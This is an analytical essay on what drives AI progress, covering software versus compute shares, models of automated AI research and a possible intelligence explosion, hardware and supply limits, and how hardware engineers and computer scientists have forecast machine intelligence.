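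Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training grows 3.5-fold a year, which leaves a factor of about 1.4 in the yearly growth of computation for chips that deliver more computation for the money. On a logarithmic scale, higher spending, including on longer runs, therefore accounts for 78 per cent of the growth in computation and better chips for 22 per cent.

| Efficiency gain a year | Software | Higher spending | Better chips |
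|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 41% | 46% | 13% |
| 6-fold | 53% | 37% | 10% |
| 16-fold | 63% | 29% | 8% |
| 60-fold | 72% | 22% | 6% |

The first two rows use estimates from 2024 and 2025 for language models, and the last two use MIRI's catch-up rates. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies yearly factors of 1.5, 2.5 and 3. The factor of 3 is for algorithms, so software's share is 45 per cent. Better chips contribute the least on all of these figures.

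The last two rows combine the leaders' computation with the followers' efficiency, so they probably overstate software's share at the frontier. As a rough check, the best models gained about 0.55 units of capability a year on the Rosetta Stone scale, with a likely range of 0.45 to 0.67. With k at 0.168 and computation growing fivefold a year, they would have gained 0.96 units a year if efficiency grew 60-fold a year, and 0.74 if it grew 16-fold. With the lower k of LLaMA 3.1, these figures fall to 0.68 and 0.53, so the check counts against the 60-fold rate but doesn't exclude the 16-fold one.

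*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) gives software much less credit. It attributes advances at the frontier mainly to growth in computation, which increased nearly 5,000-fold, while methods shared by all developers contributed a 7.5-fold gain. On the same logarithmic scale, the shared methods account for 19 per cent of the combined gain. That figure excludes methods that individual developers keep to themselves, and the computation needed to reach a given capability differs by up to 61-fold between developers.

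Gains that depend on scale create a deeper problem, because software's share of progress then depends on which change is counted first. Suppose a developer moves from LSTMs at 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP to the methods of 2023 at 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. Computation grows 1.3 million-fold, and by Gundlach and colleagues' figures the new methods bring a 3,360-fold gain at the larger budget but only a 20-fold gain at the smaller one. If the developer increases computation first and then changes the methods, software gets 37 per cent of the total. If the methods change first, software gets 13 per cent, and the rest of their gain appears only as the budget grows. The start and end points are the same in both cases, and the data give no reason to prefer either order.

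The shares also don't show what would have happened without cheaper computing. A commenter on *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* argues that if the price of computing had stayed constant, researchers would never have found most of the better algorithms, because they found them by trial and error. Some of the growth in the spending column also came from progress in software, because companies spent more on chips after better methods had produced models that people would pay for.

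## Whether computing power or research ideas limit AI now, 2025–2026

Computing power and algorithms have grown together, so we cannot tell from the past what would happen if only research labour grew. The question now matters in practice because AI systems do part of AI research. According to Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, the effective workforce of each leading American laboratory will grow within a year or two from a few thousand to tens of thousands, and then to hundreds of thousands, most of them AI systems. The supply of chips is unlikely to grow as fast.

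Progress will speed up if the new researchers find better algorithms for existing chips, but not if they mostly wait for experiments to finish. The speedup might even become a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster on a fixed amount of hardware.

### What ten times the labour would add

Hanson asked Moravec in 1998 for a formula that gives research output for any combination of researchers and computing power. Economists now use this one:

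Y = [αK<sup>ρ</sup> + (1 − α)L<sup>ρ</sup>]<sup>1/ρ</sup>

Y is research output, K is the computing power available for experiments, L is research labour, and α is a weight between 0 and 1. ρ determines how easily one input can replace the other, which economists usually express as the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). If σ is above 1, enough labour can make up for any shortage of computing power, but if σ is below 1, output has a ceiling that only more computing power can raise. At σ = 1 the formula becomes the product K<sup>α</sup>L<sup>1−α</sup>, and at σ = 0 the scarcer input alone determines output.

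Suppose α is 0.5, both inputs start at 1, and labour rises tenfold while computing power stays fixed. If σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1 and output is 1/(0.5 + 0.5/10), or about 1.8.

| Increase in labour | Output at σ = 0.5 | Output at σ = 1 | Output at σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100-fold | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000-fold | 1.998 | 32 | 266 |

At σ = 0.5, output never exceeds 2, however much labour there is. But after a tenfold increase in labour, the highest and lowest results still differ by only a factor of 2.4. The early years of automated research may therefore not show which case is true.

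A low σ also makes chips more valuable as labour becomes plentiful. At σ = 0.5, doubling computing power would increase output by a third before the tenfold rise in labour and by 83 per cent after it.

### When faster research feeds itself

More output does not by itself produce an explosion, because ideas may get harder to find. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, combine the two effects. If A is the quality of a company's algorithms, it improves at the rate

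θ × A<sup>φ</sup> × F(K, L)<sup>λ</sup>.

F is the formula above and θ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for researchers who duplicate each other's work. The exponent φ describes how existing progress affects further progress. If φ is below 1, a constant research effort produces smaller and smaller percentage gains.

AI researchers add a loop to this, since better algorithms let the same chips run more of them, so L grows with A. Whether growth then becomes explosive depends on σ:

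| Elasticity of substitution | Condition for explosive growth |
|---|---|
| σ above 1 | φ + λ > 1 |
| σ = 1 | φ + (1 − α)λ > 1 |
| σ below 1 | φ > 1 |

For example, if φ is 0.5 and λ is 0.7, growth explodes when σ is above 1, because the sum is 1.2. When σ is 1 and α is 0.5, the sum is only 0.85 and growth slows. When σ is below 1, growth explodes only if φ is above 1, but then a constant number of human researchers would have been enough to start an explosion. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible.

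In a 2025 report for Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued from historical data that automated research could outrun the growing difficulty of finding ideas and so cause a software intelligence explosion. An earlier survey of such data by Ege Erdil and two colleagues also found it possible that φ + λ exceeds 1, though the evidence was mixed. Erdil and others who doubt that an explosion will happen can accept this, because their objection is that research also needs computing power, which automated researchers cannot supply just by thinking.

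Labour can replace some experiments. A researcher with more time can design each test more carefully, drop bad ideas before testing them, and try the rest on small models. Testing on small models works only if the results indicate how large models will perform. Gundlach and colleagues found that the most valuable changes of the past decade helped large models far more than small ones, so small tests would have understated their benefits.

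Human labour may also run short in the tasks that AI systems cannot yet do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* models research as many interdependent tasks. Better technology makes AI researchers cheaper to run and also shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. Cheaper AI researchers help only to a limited extent while people must still do some of the tasks. By design, the model excludes shortages of computing power for training and experiments, so a favourable result would not rebut Erdil's objection.

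### Two estimates from the same four companies

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When researchers become more expensive relative to chips, a company that can easily replace one with the other will buy many more chips per researcher, so the size of that change gives σ.

Counting all research computing as the input gave an elasticity of substitution between labour and computing (σ) of 2.58. At that value, a tenfold rise in wages relative to the price of computing went with about a 380-fold rise in computing per researcher. On that estimate, labour can easily replace computing power.

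They then counted only how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its leading models. These experiments became more expensive even though computing became cheaper. If the price of an operation falls to a fifth while the leading training run grows a thousandfold, one full-size experiment costs 200 times as much. Companies kept paying for them, and they estimated σ at −0.10. The formula does not allow a negative value, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. With α at 0.5, ten times the labour would multiply output by 4.6 on the first estimate of σ, but would add nothing if σ is zero.

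The second estimate has a serious flaw. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was a third of each company's training computation every year. This treats the number of full-size experiments as constant, and they warn that the result could be badly wrong. The assumption also puts training computation on both sides of the equation, which partly explains why the equation fits the data so closely.

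Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 10 per cent of its research and development computing in 2024 for final training runs and 90 per cent for experiments. That is nine times as much computing for experiments as for final training, whereas Whitfill and Wu assumed a third as much. A constant error in this ratio would not change σ, but a ratio that rose over the years would distort both estimates.

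The first estimate is also uncertain. It falls to 1.49 when only data from 2020 onwards are used, with a margin of error that includes 1. It fell to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing differently. They describe this result as qualitatively similar, although it is below the threshold of 1. The practical difference may still be small. With α at 0.5, a σ of 0.89 caps output at about 325 times its original level, so computing power would become a hard limit only after a very large speed-up.

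All of this rests on 27 yearly observations and on headcounts that include sales and office staff. Whitfill and Wu are also among the nine co-authors of Cunningham's paper, which calls their findings inconclusive. It proposes that laboratories give research teams random amounts of labour and computing power and compare the results. A much cheaper method would be to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

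### How much a better model has to help

Cunningham and colleagues also use a method that does not require σ. They ask how much each improvement in a model has to help its developers before progress can speed up without more people or chips.

They measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI calculates using the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. In past data, each additional point took about 15 per cent more training computation, and they assume that a 15 per cent gain in algorithmic efficiency would have the same effect. They estimate that efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year, so 1 per cent more effort goes with 1 per cent more efficiency. Therefore, if a model that is one point better raises research effort by more than 15 per cent, the extra effort produces more than one further point, and progress accelerates.

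They roughly estimate the actual figure at 9 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the company released in February 2025 along with its first coding agent. Anthropic's staff later reported that a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 per cent a point, compounded.

The threshold depends heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, as Ho guesses, and effort still triples, the threshold drops to about 7 per cent, which is below the estimate. If efficiency grows 2.5-fold, the figure that Cunningham and colleagues take from Gundlach's work for frontier models, the threshold is 18 per cent.

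But the 9 per cent is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff overestimated their gain, and labour is only one input to research. By one estimate, researchers' salaries are about a third of the cost of developing a model. If labour's contribution to research effort matches that share, a fourfold gain in labour raises total effort only 1.6-fold, or 3 per cent per point, which is below all three thresholds.

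An average over 16 points also doesn't show whether the figure has risen recently. If the whole gain came in the last eight points, it would be 19 per cent a point, or 6 per cent after the same correction for labour's share. Cunningham and colleagues expect the figure to keep rising and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

AI systems might speed up AI progress only temporarily. If half the cost of training comes from steps AI systems can improve and half from steps they can't, making the first half ten times as efficient reduces the total cost from 100 to 55, and making it free reduces the total only to 50. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. They also expect AI systems to help most where a program can easily check the result. Algorithms could then improve quickly while abilities that are harder to test, such as judging which research is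 worth doing, improve slowly.

### The laboratories' own figures

Most evidence about automated research comes from companies that sell AI. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's staff wrote code by hand until 2023, then copied short pieces from chatbots, and from 2025 used agents that could write and edit entire files. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that by 2026 Claude wrote 80 per cent of the company's code, up from less than 5 per cent before the first coding agent, and that each person produced eight times as much code.

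Producing eight times as much code speeds up research by less than eightfold, because writing code is only part of the work. If it takes a quarter of a project's time and becomes eight times as fast, the whole project goes only 28 per cent faster. Code can also get longer without getting better. In a survey by METR, an organisation that assesses the risks of leading AI systems, technical workers estimated their own gain at 1.4- to 2-fold. Such estimates can be wrong even about whether AI tools help or hinder, since an experiment found that the tools of early 2025 made experienced programmers slower.

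OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing that went to coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, so the share must have been at most 1 per cent at the start. A chart that Willison (2026) reproduces shows the median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on coding agents rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. Over 250 working days, that would come to $150,000 a year.

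These figures show how much OpenAI uses its agents, and presumably that it finds them worth the money, but not how much they speed up its research. They also weaken the assumption that AI labour can become abundant while computing power stays scarce. AI agents that do research run on chips, so a laboratory with a fixed number of chips has to divide them between the agents and their experiments.

Tests of research ability have had mixed results. Anthropic compared its models' decisions at points in real research projects with those of human researchers. Mythos Preview made the better decision 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for the 2025 models. Leading models also beat people who had 8 to 40 hours to optimise a program, but they solved few complex debugging problems. In September 2026 the writer Ramez Naam asked where the intelligence explosion was, and interpreted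 OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat.

METR's test used a public contest in which people try to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Contestants had made training 33 times as fast through 82 improvements. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, each 1 per cent gain took an average of about 16 hours of work, or about $2,500, and most of those hours went into ideas that failed. METR then let six AI models continue from a record set in March 2026, with a budget of up to $10,000. That would have paid for four 1 per cent gains at the human rate. The models made only small improvements.

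Starting from such a polished program may be unfair to the models, since people had already found the easy gains. But AI researchers everywhere will face the same problem once they have made the easy improvements themselves. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an agent to a robot that picks the low-hanging apples. The robot helps a great deal at first, but the number of apples it picks early on is a poor guide to how many it can reach.

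Forecasters can expect AI development to be automated soon without expecting it to speed up much. In August 2025, experts gave a median chance of 20 per cent that the growth of effective compute would triple by 2029, and forecasters with strong records gave 8 per cent. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. Such a system could still take as long as people do to build that successor if it had to wait for the same chips.

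### Dettmers on the limits of chips

Tim Dettmers, who teaches at Carnegie Mellon and is known for methods that let large models run on less memory, thinks both hardware and software are close to their limits. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (10 December 2025), he complained that people who forecast machine intelligence treat computation as abstract and overlook its physical side. Hillis had made a similar complaint about computer scientists in 1981.

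Like Sutherland and Mead in 1977, Dettmers stresses that smaller transistors make processing fast but leave the movement of data slow. He points out that the small memories inside a processor all use the same technology, but the larger ones are slower because signals have to travel farther. He says a designer could easily put 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP/s on one chip but could not supply the chip with data fast enough to make it useful.

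He also argues that steady improvement in any field takes exponentially growing resources. In AI, exponentially better chips used to provide those resources, but he says their performance per dollar peaked around 2018. Since then, designers have relied on one-time improvements such as circuits for multiplying matrices, faster memory, and shorter number formats. Better arrangements of many chips in one rack would help until 2026 or 2027. He therefore expected scaling to continue for one or perhaps two more years.

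Dettmers's date of 2018 is wrong for the price buyers pay for computation. Average performance per dollar rose about 2.5-fold between early 2023 and late 2025, according to Epoch AI's sales data. Dettmers could reply that much of the gain came from a different mix of chips and from shorter number formats, which can't get much shorter.

Dettmers's account of costs is also out of date. He says that developers used to pay roughly linear costs for linear progress and that costs have only now become exponential. But the cost of training leading language models had already been growing 3.5-fold a year, which is more than 500-fold in five years. If chips stopped improving tomorrow and budgets kept growing as before, training computation would still grow 3.5-fold a year. The nearer limit is how long anyone will pay for that growth, which we can't predict from his physics.

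Some forecasters do account for the physical limits. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* models how far transistors can shrink and concludes that progress in graphics processors will stop between about 2027 and 2035, at 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic. The $1,000 card of 2025 already reaches about 5.6 × 10<sup>13</sup>, so by this model a single processor could become about 2 to 18 times faster. The model assumes no fundamentally new kind of transistor.

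In earlier forum comments, Dettmers said that the brain packs computation many orders of magnitude more densely than any classical computer people will ever design. Even if he is right, a machine as capable as a brain doesn't have to be as small or use as little energy. By Carlsmith's estimate of 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, about 18 of those cards would have enough raw speed.

The claim in the essay's title also depends on Dettmers's broad definition of AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as a system that can do everything people do, including physical work. He thinks robots will have little effect because data about the physical world costs too much to collect. A computer system that did most intellectual work as well as people would not meet his definition, and his argument about robots gives no reason to doubt that one could be built.

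He argues against an intelligence explosion on the grounds that AI researchers could not speed up the development and manufacture of memory chips, and that the Transformer is already close to the physical optimum. Two of his own projects suggest that software can improve more than this implies, even without changes to the Transformer. In January 2026 he described raising a small model's score on a test of fixing software bugs from 0 to 24 per cent, close to the 25 per cent of OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o. He did it mostly by correcting small errors in how the model referred to functions in a program and called its tools. His group later trained competitive coding agents with only five researchers and, at first, 32 graphics processors, by finding a cheap way to generate training data.

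### Fu on unused capacity

Dan Fu answered within days in the essay *Yes, AGI Can Happen*. He is a professor at the University of California, San Diego, and a vice-president of Together AI, where he leads research on kernels, the small programs that carry out calculations on a graphics processor. Together AI sells computing for AI, so it benefits if customers believe that more computing will help.

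Fu mainly argues that developers waste most of the computing capacity they have. According to his figures in Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), leading training runs, such as DeepSeek-V3's, often use only about 20 per cent of their chips' peak arithmetic speed, and chips that run finished models often use less than 10 per cent. He thinks better programs and 4-bit training could bring the next tenfold gain in performance.

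If training uses 20 per cent of the chips' peak capacity, perfect use would make it five times as fast. Moving from 8-bit to 4-bit arithmetic could at most roughly double that, so Fu's tenfold gain would require every chip to work at its peak all the time. Raising use to 50 per cent and moving to 4-bit arithmetic would give a fivefold gain. These gains would be large, but at the recent rate, training computation grows fivefold in one year and tenfold in about 17 months.

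Dettmers can also cite the low percentages as evidence for his side. Chips running a language model are idle largely because they are waiting for data from memory, which is the problem he describes. Better software can remove some of that waiting. A kernel can fetch a number once and reuse it, and a server can process many users' requests together. A utilisation figure combines this avoidable waiting with the waiting that the wires and memory impose, so it isn't enough to determine how much capacity is available.

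Fu also calls current models a lagging indicator, because developers trained them on older chips and smaller clusters than they are now installing. Nvidia has announced its Rubin Ultra rack system for 2027, but Nesov, in *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, expects most of the installation to finish only in 2029. Even if Dettmers is right that rack designs stop improving by 2027, developers would still be gaining from the 2027 designs in 2029.

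Progress in 2026 also counts against Dettmers's suggestion that Google's latest Gemini model might mark a plateau. Mythos Preview, for example, made better research decisions than any 2025 model in Anthropic's comparison.

When the two men debated in January 2026, they agreed about more than their titles suggest. According to the notes to The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), Fu thought AI agents could already help with writing kernels, which he considered among the hardest programming tasks. Dettmers advised people to use agents or be left behind. If agents write better kernels, they will get more computing power from existing chips, the kind of gain a software intelligence explosion needs. But the limit on this gain is low, since no program can use more than 100 per cent of a chip.

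### The supply of chips, memory and data centres

In practice, the stock of hardware grows. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months. Epoch's figure for November 2026 is lower, at 2.6-fold in a year, or a doubling every nine months.

Training computation for the leading language models has grown faster than that, at fivefold a year, but the rate is only about 3.6-fold without the growth that came from longer training runs. Epoch estimates that lengthening runs further will become uneconomic around 2027. After that, the largest runs can keep growing fivefold a year only by using a larger share of the world's chips each year.

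An older forecast shows how easily the predicted dates of such limits can change. *AI and Compute* predicted that the largest training runs would need more AI chips than the cloud could supply by December 2025, or by December 2026 if its estimate of the supply was ten times too low. That error would delay the limit by only a year if demand grew tenfold a year, but demand has grown about half as fast, and chip makers have expanded production.

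Memory has been the most visible shortage in the chip supply, first for AI chips and then for ordinary graphics cards. Higher prices give manufacturers a reason to build more factories, but building them takes years. Dettmers counts better memory among the few hardware improvements still to come, so a shortage delays gains that even he expects.

Data centres need land, electricity and permission. According to figures that Cunningham and colleagues take from *The Economist*, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026, and of projects worth $85 billion over three years. That $85 billion is less than two quarters of spending on AI chips at the late-2025 rate, and a developer can often build somewhere else. So far, opposition has probably delayed the growth of computing power more than limited it. Cunningham and colleagues think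 electricity or capital could become the tighter constraint.

Capital depends partly on AI companies' revenue, which has grown about threefold a year. The cost of training has grown a little faster, and investors have paid most of the difference. If a better model brings in more money, its developer can buy more chips and train a better one still. This loop could speed up progress even if σ is low, because computing power would rise along with AI labour. It would be slower than a software explosion, because building factories and power stations takes longer than copying programs.

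Training data may run short before chips do. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* estimates that the initial training of a leading 2028 model could use up to 20 times the effective compute of a 2026 model's, but would need 4.5 times as much text as developers will have. It is unclear how much of the 20-fold gain the text shortage would cancel. Developers could repeat the text or have other models write more, but finding out which works better would take experiments on large models.

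## Which profession has been more optimistic, 2000–2026

The usual argument for thinking that hardware engineers are the optimists is that each generation of chips improves on the last by a similar factor, so they expect the gains to continue. Programmers spend much of their time repairing code that broke when somebody changed one part of it, so they supposedly don't expect steady progress. An optimist here is anyone who expects machine intelligence soon, even if they dread it.

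Chip engineers do have a trend to extrapolate, so part of the argument is sound. Coefficient Giving, the funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, thinks it is probably easier to predict how much computation a given sum will buy in 20 years than which kind of computer will do it. But trusting the trend doesn't commit engineers to an early date for machine intelligence, so we have to look at what the two professions have predicted.

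### Lanier's technologists

In 2000 Lanier wrote an essay attacking the prediction of a turning point around 2020. He observed that "technologists, rather than natural scientists, have tended to be vocal" about such a turning point.

Lanier's remark gives little support to the common belief. He was contrasting technologists, who include both programmers and chip designers, with people like biologists. The forecasters he named were Kurzweil, Moravec and Eric Drexler, who is known for his work on nanotechnology, and none of them designed processors for a living. Lanier also wrote that a large number of his friends and colleagues believed some version of the forecast. He was a computer scientist, so many of those colleagues presumably were too. He was also describing the people who spoke up, and quieter members of their professions may have thought differently.

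Computer scientists differed widely at a conference that October. Carnegie Mellon University was opening a new computer centre and had invited experts to discuss how computers would affect the world by 2050. According to Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligentsia* (2000), most of them were "true believers". Kurzweil expected machines as intelligent as people by 2030. Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, took the prospect seriously enough to want limits on the technology.

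Raj Reddy and David Gelernter were sceptical for reasons other than brittle code. Reddy, who founded the university's Robotics Institute and had pioneered speech recognition, said that none of these predictions would come true, because he did not think society would invest billions of dollars in robots that exceed human abilities. He was wrong about the money, at least for AI in general, because buyers now spend tens of billions of dollars a quarter on AI chips. Gelernter, a specialist in parallel programming at Yale, thought no computer would think until it could reproduce the whole range of the mind, including emotions and dreams.

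### Who argues from hardware

Markoff (2016) notes in the *New York Times* that the idea of a technological singularity rests on Moore's law. The singularity is the point at which machines surpass people and set off an intelligence explosion. But the best-known people to argue for it from hardware trends worked mainly on software. Moravec wrote vision programs for robots. Kurzweil's companies developed programs that read printed text and recognised speech, and Forbes (2009) called him an "author and programmer". Vinge taught mathematics and computer science.

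The most famous premature forecasts also came from AI research. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that by 1985 machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Markoff recalls a 1958 *New York Times* report that the US Navy planned to build a "thinking machine" based on the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt's neural-network research. The newspaper expected the machine to take about a year to build and cost about $100,000.

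Computer scientists also wrote some of the best-known objections. The theorist Scott Aaronson answered Kurzweil in *The Singularity Is Far*. He granted that people might build superintelligent AI within a century, but thought it less likely than many enthusiasts supposed. Whether computer science seems optimistic or sceptical therefore depends on which of the two is taken to represent it. Perhaps hardware engineers got their reputation because the argument is about hardware, and people assumed that chip makers were the ones making it.

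### Two men from Intel

Even Gordon Moore said "I am a skeptic" when asked about the singularity. IEEE Spectrum's *The Singularity* (2008) quotes him as thinking it unlikely, at least for a long time, though he did not know why he felt that way. The reason he offered was about human evolution, not chips. He said evolution had produced more than intellect, and he could not see how machines would match all of it, including the use of fingers, "even if we get them so they're intellectually more capable than humans".

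In that last clause, Moore allowed for a machine that is intellectually more capable than people, which would count as machine intelligence even if it had no fingers. He did not say whether or when he expected one.

Intel's chief technology officer, Justin Rattner, sounded much more enthusiastic in the same year. *The Singularity Will Go Mainstream* (2008), a blog post about that year's Singularity Summit in San Jose, lists his talk as "Countdown to Singularity". The headline of HPCwire's *Intel CTO* (2009) summarised his view as "Machines Could Ultimately Match Human Intelligence". Moore might have accepted this cautious claim, since "could ultimately" sets no date.

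Moore had retired from running Intel and was answering a journalist's question, while Rattner was speaking for a company that wanted people to be excited about future chips. TechPowerUp reports that at an Intel keynote, Rattner showed tiny silicon hemispheres that might one day be part of shape-changing materials, and a colleague discussed research to keep Moore's law going through the next decade and beyond.

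Even chip engineers with inside knowledge cannot see very far ahead. In *Singularity review repost*, Quiggin (2012) recalls Moore noting that the industry's plans had never extended more than two or three generations. This helps Kurzweil in one way, because later generations had always arrived anyway. But if a generation takes two years, the plans cover only four to six years. In 2008, Kurzweil's date of 2029 was 21 years away, or about ten doublings, so chip engineers had to extrapolate for most of that period, as everyone else did.

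### The 2008 panel

IEEE Spectrum asked other well-known people about the same subject and published articles by several more. The table gives the views of those whose work is most relevant to the comparison.

| Person | Main work | View of the singularity in 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Gordon Moore | Chips; co-founded Intel | Unlikely, at least for a long time |
| T.J. Rodgers | Chips; founded and ran Cypress Semiconductor | Does not believe in it |
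| Gordon Bell | Computer design at Digital Equipment Corporation | Basically supports the idea; no date |
| Jeff Hawkins | Handheld computers, then models of the brain | Never, though machines may surpass people |
| Vernor Vinge | Computer science teaching and fiction | Would be surprised if not by 2030 |
| Rodney Brooks | Robotics | Human-like machines eventually, but not before 2030 |
| Jim Fruchterman | Programs that read printed text | Plausible; no date |
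| Douglas Hofstadter | Computer models of thought | Not in the next couple of centuries |

Two of the three people who had spent their careers on chips or computer design were sceptics. This is the opposite of the common belief, but three people are too few to refute it. If hardware engineers were evenly divided, three chosen at random would include at least two sceptics half the time. If 70 per cent were optimists, this would still happen more than one time in five. The software forecasts in the table range from 2030 to some time after 2200, so their average would mean very little.

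People's views on the singularity also don't show what they thought about machine intelligence. Hawkins said that a runaway improvement in intelligence would never happen, because intelligence depends largely on experience and training and because exponential growth always runs out of resources. Yet he expected people to build machines more intelligent than themselves, possibly quickly. He counts as a sceptic of the singularity, although he might have given an earlier date for machine intelligence than some believers.

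The chip makers did not rely on their knowledge of chips either. Rodgers compared singularities to extraterrestrial life and said that if they were there, "we would have seen it by now". Bell questioned how exponential growth would carry over from one stage of the process to the next. The objection that processing power is not "a pixie dust that magically solves all your problems" came instead from Steven Pinker, a psychologist with no professional connection to hardware.

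### The 2017 panel

Nine years later, IEEE Spectrum asked another group when computers would be as capable as the brain, and published their answers in *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner—or Hundreds of Years Away* (2017).

| Person | Main work | Date given in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Carver Mead | Chip design | None |
| Ruchir Puri | Chief architect of IBM's Watson | "A while" |
| Ray Kurzweil | Speech and text recognition | By 2029 |
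| Jürgen Schmidhuber | Neural networks | "Soon", for the raw power of a brain |
| Gary Marcus | Psychology and AI | 20 to 50 years, for reading and reasoning |
| Rodney Brooks | Robotics | Well over 100 years |
| Nick Bostrom | Philosophy | A small number of decades is credible |
| Martine Rothblatt | Founded a transhumanist movement | This century |
| Robin Hanson | Economics | About a century by copying brains, otherwise two to four |

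Mead, the only chip designer in the table, gave no date. He addressed only whether he had qualms, saying that the good from technology had outweighed the bad over the past century. The panel therefore provides no basis for comparing hardware engineers' forecasts with anyone else's. People who worked on AI gave dates ranging from 12 to more than 100 years away.

Schmidhuber, a computer scientist, gave the answer that relied most on hardware. He said that computing had become ten times cheaper every five years since Konrad Zuse built the first working program-controlled computer 75 years earlier. Those 15 tenfold drops make computing a million billion times cheaper, which is the figure he gave. He expected cheap devices to match the raw power of one human brain soon, and that of all ten billion human brains a few decades later. At his rate, that ten-billion-fold increase would take 50 years.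 Like Moravec, he was forecasting hardware, although he also thought that researchers already knew the principles of the software.

Brooks's answers show how much a date depends on the question. In 2008 he listed four abilities a generally intelligent machine would need, including the object recognition of a two-year-old and the social understanding of an eight-year-old. He thought building a machine with all four might take 10 years or 100. In 2017 he replaced the magazine's question with his own, about machines "recognizably as intelligent and as conscious as humans", and put them well over a century away. He has since referred readers to both answers for his position. He may have become more pessimistic or set a harder target by adding consciousness.

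### How editors choose and label people

*Waiting for the Rapture*, IEEE Spectrum's editorial for the 2008 issue, says the magazine invited articles from people whose achievements impressed it and who, with a few exceptions, were not on record as embracing or rejecting the singularity. This was a sensible way to get fresh articles, but it excluded many of the people with the strongest opinions, so the articles can't be used to estimate how common each opinion is. The editorial was openly hostile to Kurzweil's version of the singularity.

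IEEE Spectrum's chart *Who's who in the singularity* (2008) colour-coded Bostrom as a true believer who expected the singularity within 30 years. Bostrom pointed out that the same chart correctly quoted him as giving less than a 50 per cent chance of superintelligence by 2033. He could still have thought it more likely than not by 2038, 30 years after the chart, but the quotation doesn't cover that date. A reader who counted the coloured labels would have recorded a probability below one half as a confident forecast.

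Conferences select people too, because most attendees are already interested. Forbes reported that more than 800 people came to the 2009 Singularity Summit in New York, where a weekend ticket cost $498. There was little reason for sceptical chip engineers to buy a ticket or for the organisers to invite them to speak.

### Recent statements and commercial interests

When Moore and Rodgers gave their opinions in 2008, AI was not an important market for chips. It is now, so the head of a chip company has an interest in persuading customers that more computing will bring machine intelligence.

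Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, began his career as a chip designer and comes closest to the popular picture of the optimistic hardware engineer. At Stanford in March 2024, he guessed that within five years AI would do well on any test people set for it. But he said it was harder to give a date for broader definitions of machine intelligence, because scientists disagree about how human minds work and engineers need a defined goal. We cannot tell how much of his optimism came from his engineering background rather than his interest in selling chips.

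The people who build AI models have similar interests. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks AI will probably be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028, but he is a former journalist and belongs to neither profession. In November 2025 Ilya Sutskever, a computer scientist, expected a system that could learn as well as a person in roughly 5 to 20 years. He also said the field was returning to an age of research, which would suit his company, Safe Superintelligence, because it has far fewer chips than its largest rivals.

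Dettmers and Fu reached opposite conclusions in December 2025, although both are computer scientists who specialise in getting more out of AI chips. If knowing hardware well made people optimistic, they should have agreed. One possible explanation unrelated to profession is that Fu's company sells computing, though that doesn't make him wrong.

### What the surveys sampled

Surveys avoid some of these problems because they ask many people the same question. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran an early one in 2012 and 2013. They approached attendees of conferences on the theory of AI and on artificial general intelligence, members of the Greek AI association, and the 100 most-cited authors in AI. They asked about machines that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human.

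AI Impacts then ran a series of larger surveys. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the first, in which Katja Grace and her colleagues questioned machine learning researchers in 2016. They repeated it in 2022 and, on a larger scale, in 2023. Their definition was stricter, requiring unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

| Survey | People sampled | Replies | Year by which the chance reaches 50 per cent |
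|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Four groups connected with AI | 170 | 2040 |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | Authors at two machine learning conferences | 352 | 2061 |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | Authors at the same two conferences | 738 | About 2060 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Authors at six AI conferences and journals | 2,778 | 2047 |

None of these surveys separates hardware engineers from computer scientists. They sampled people for their connection with AI, and any chip designers who had published at one of the conferences are counted with everyone else. So the surveys can show what AI researchers expect, but not whether hardware engineers expect machine intelligence sooner than computer scientists do.

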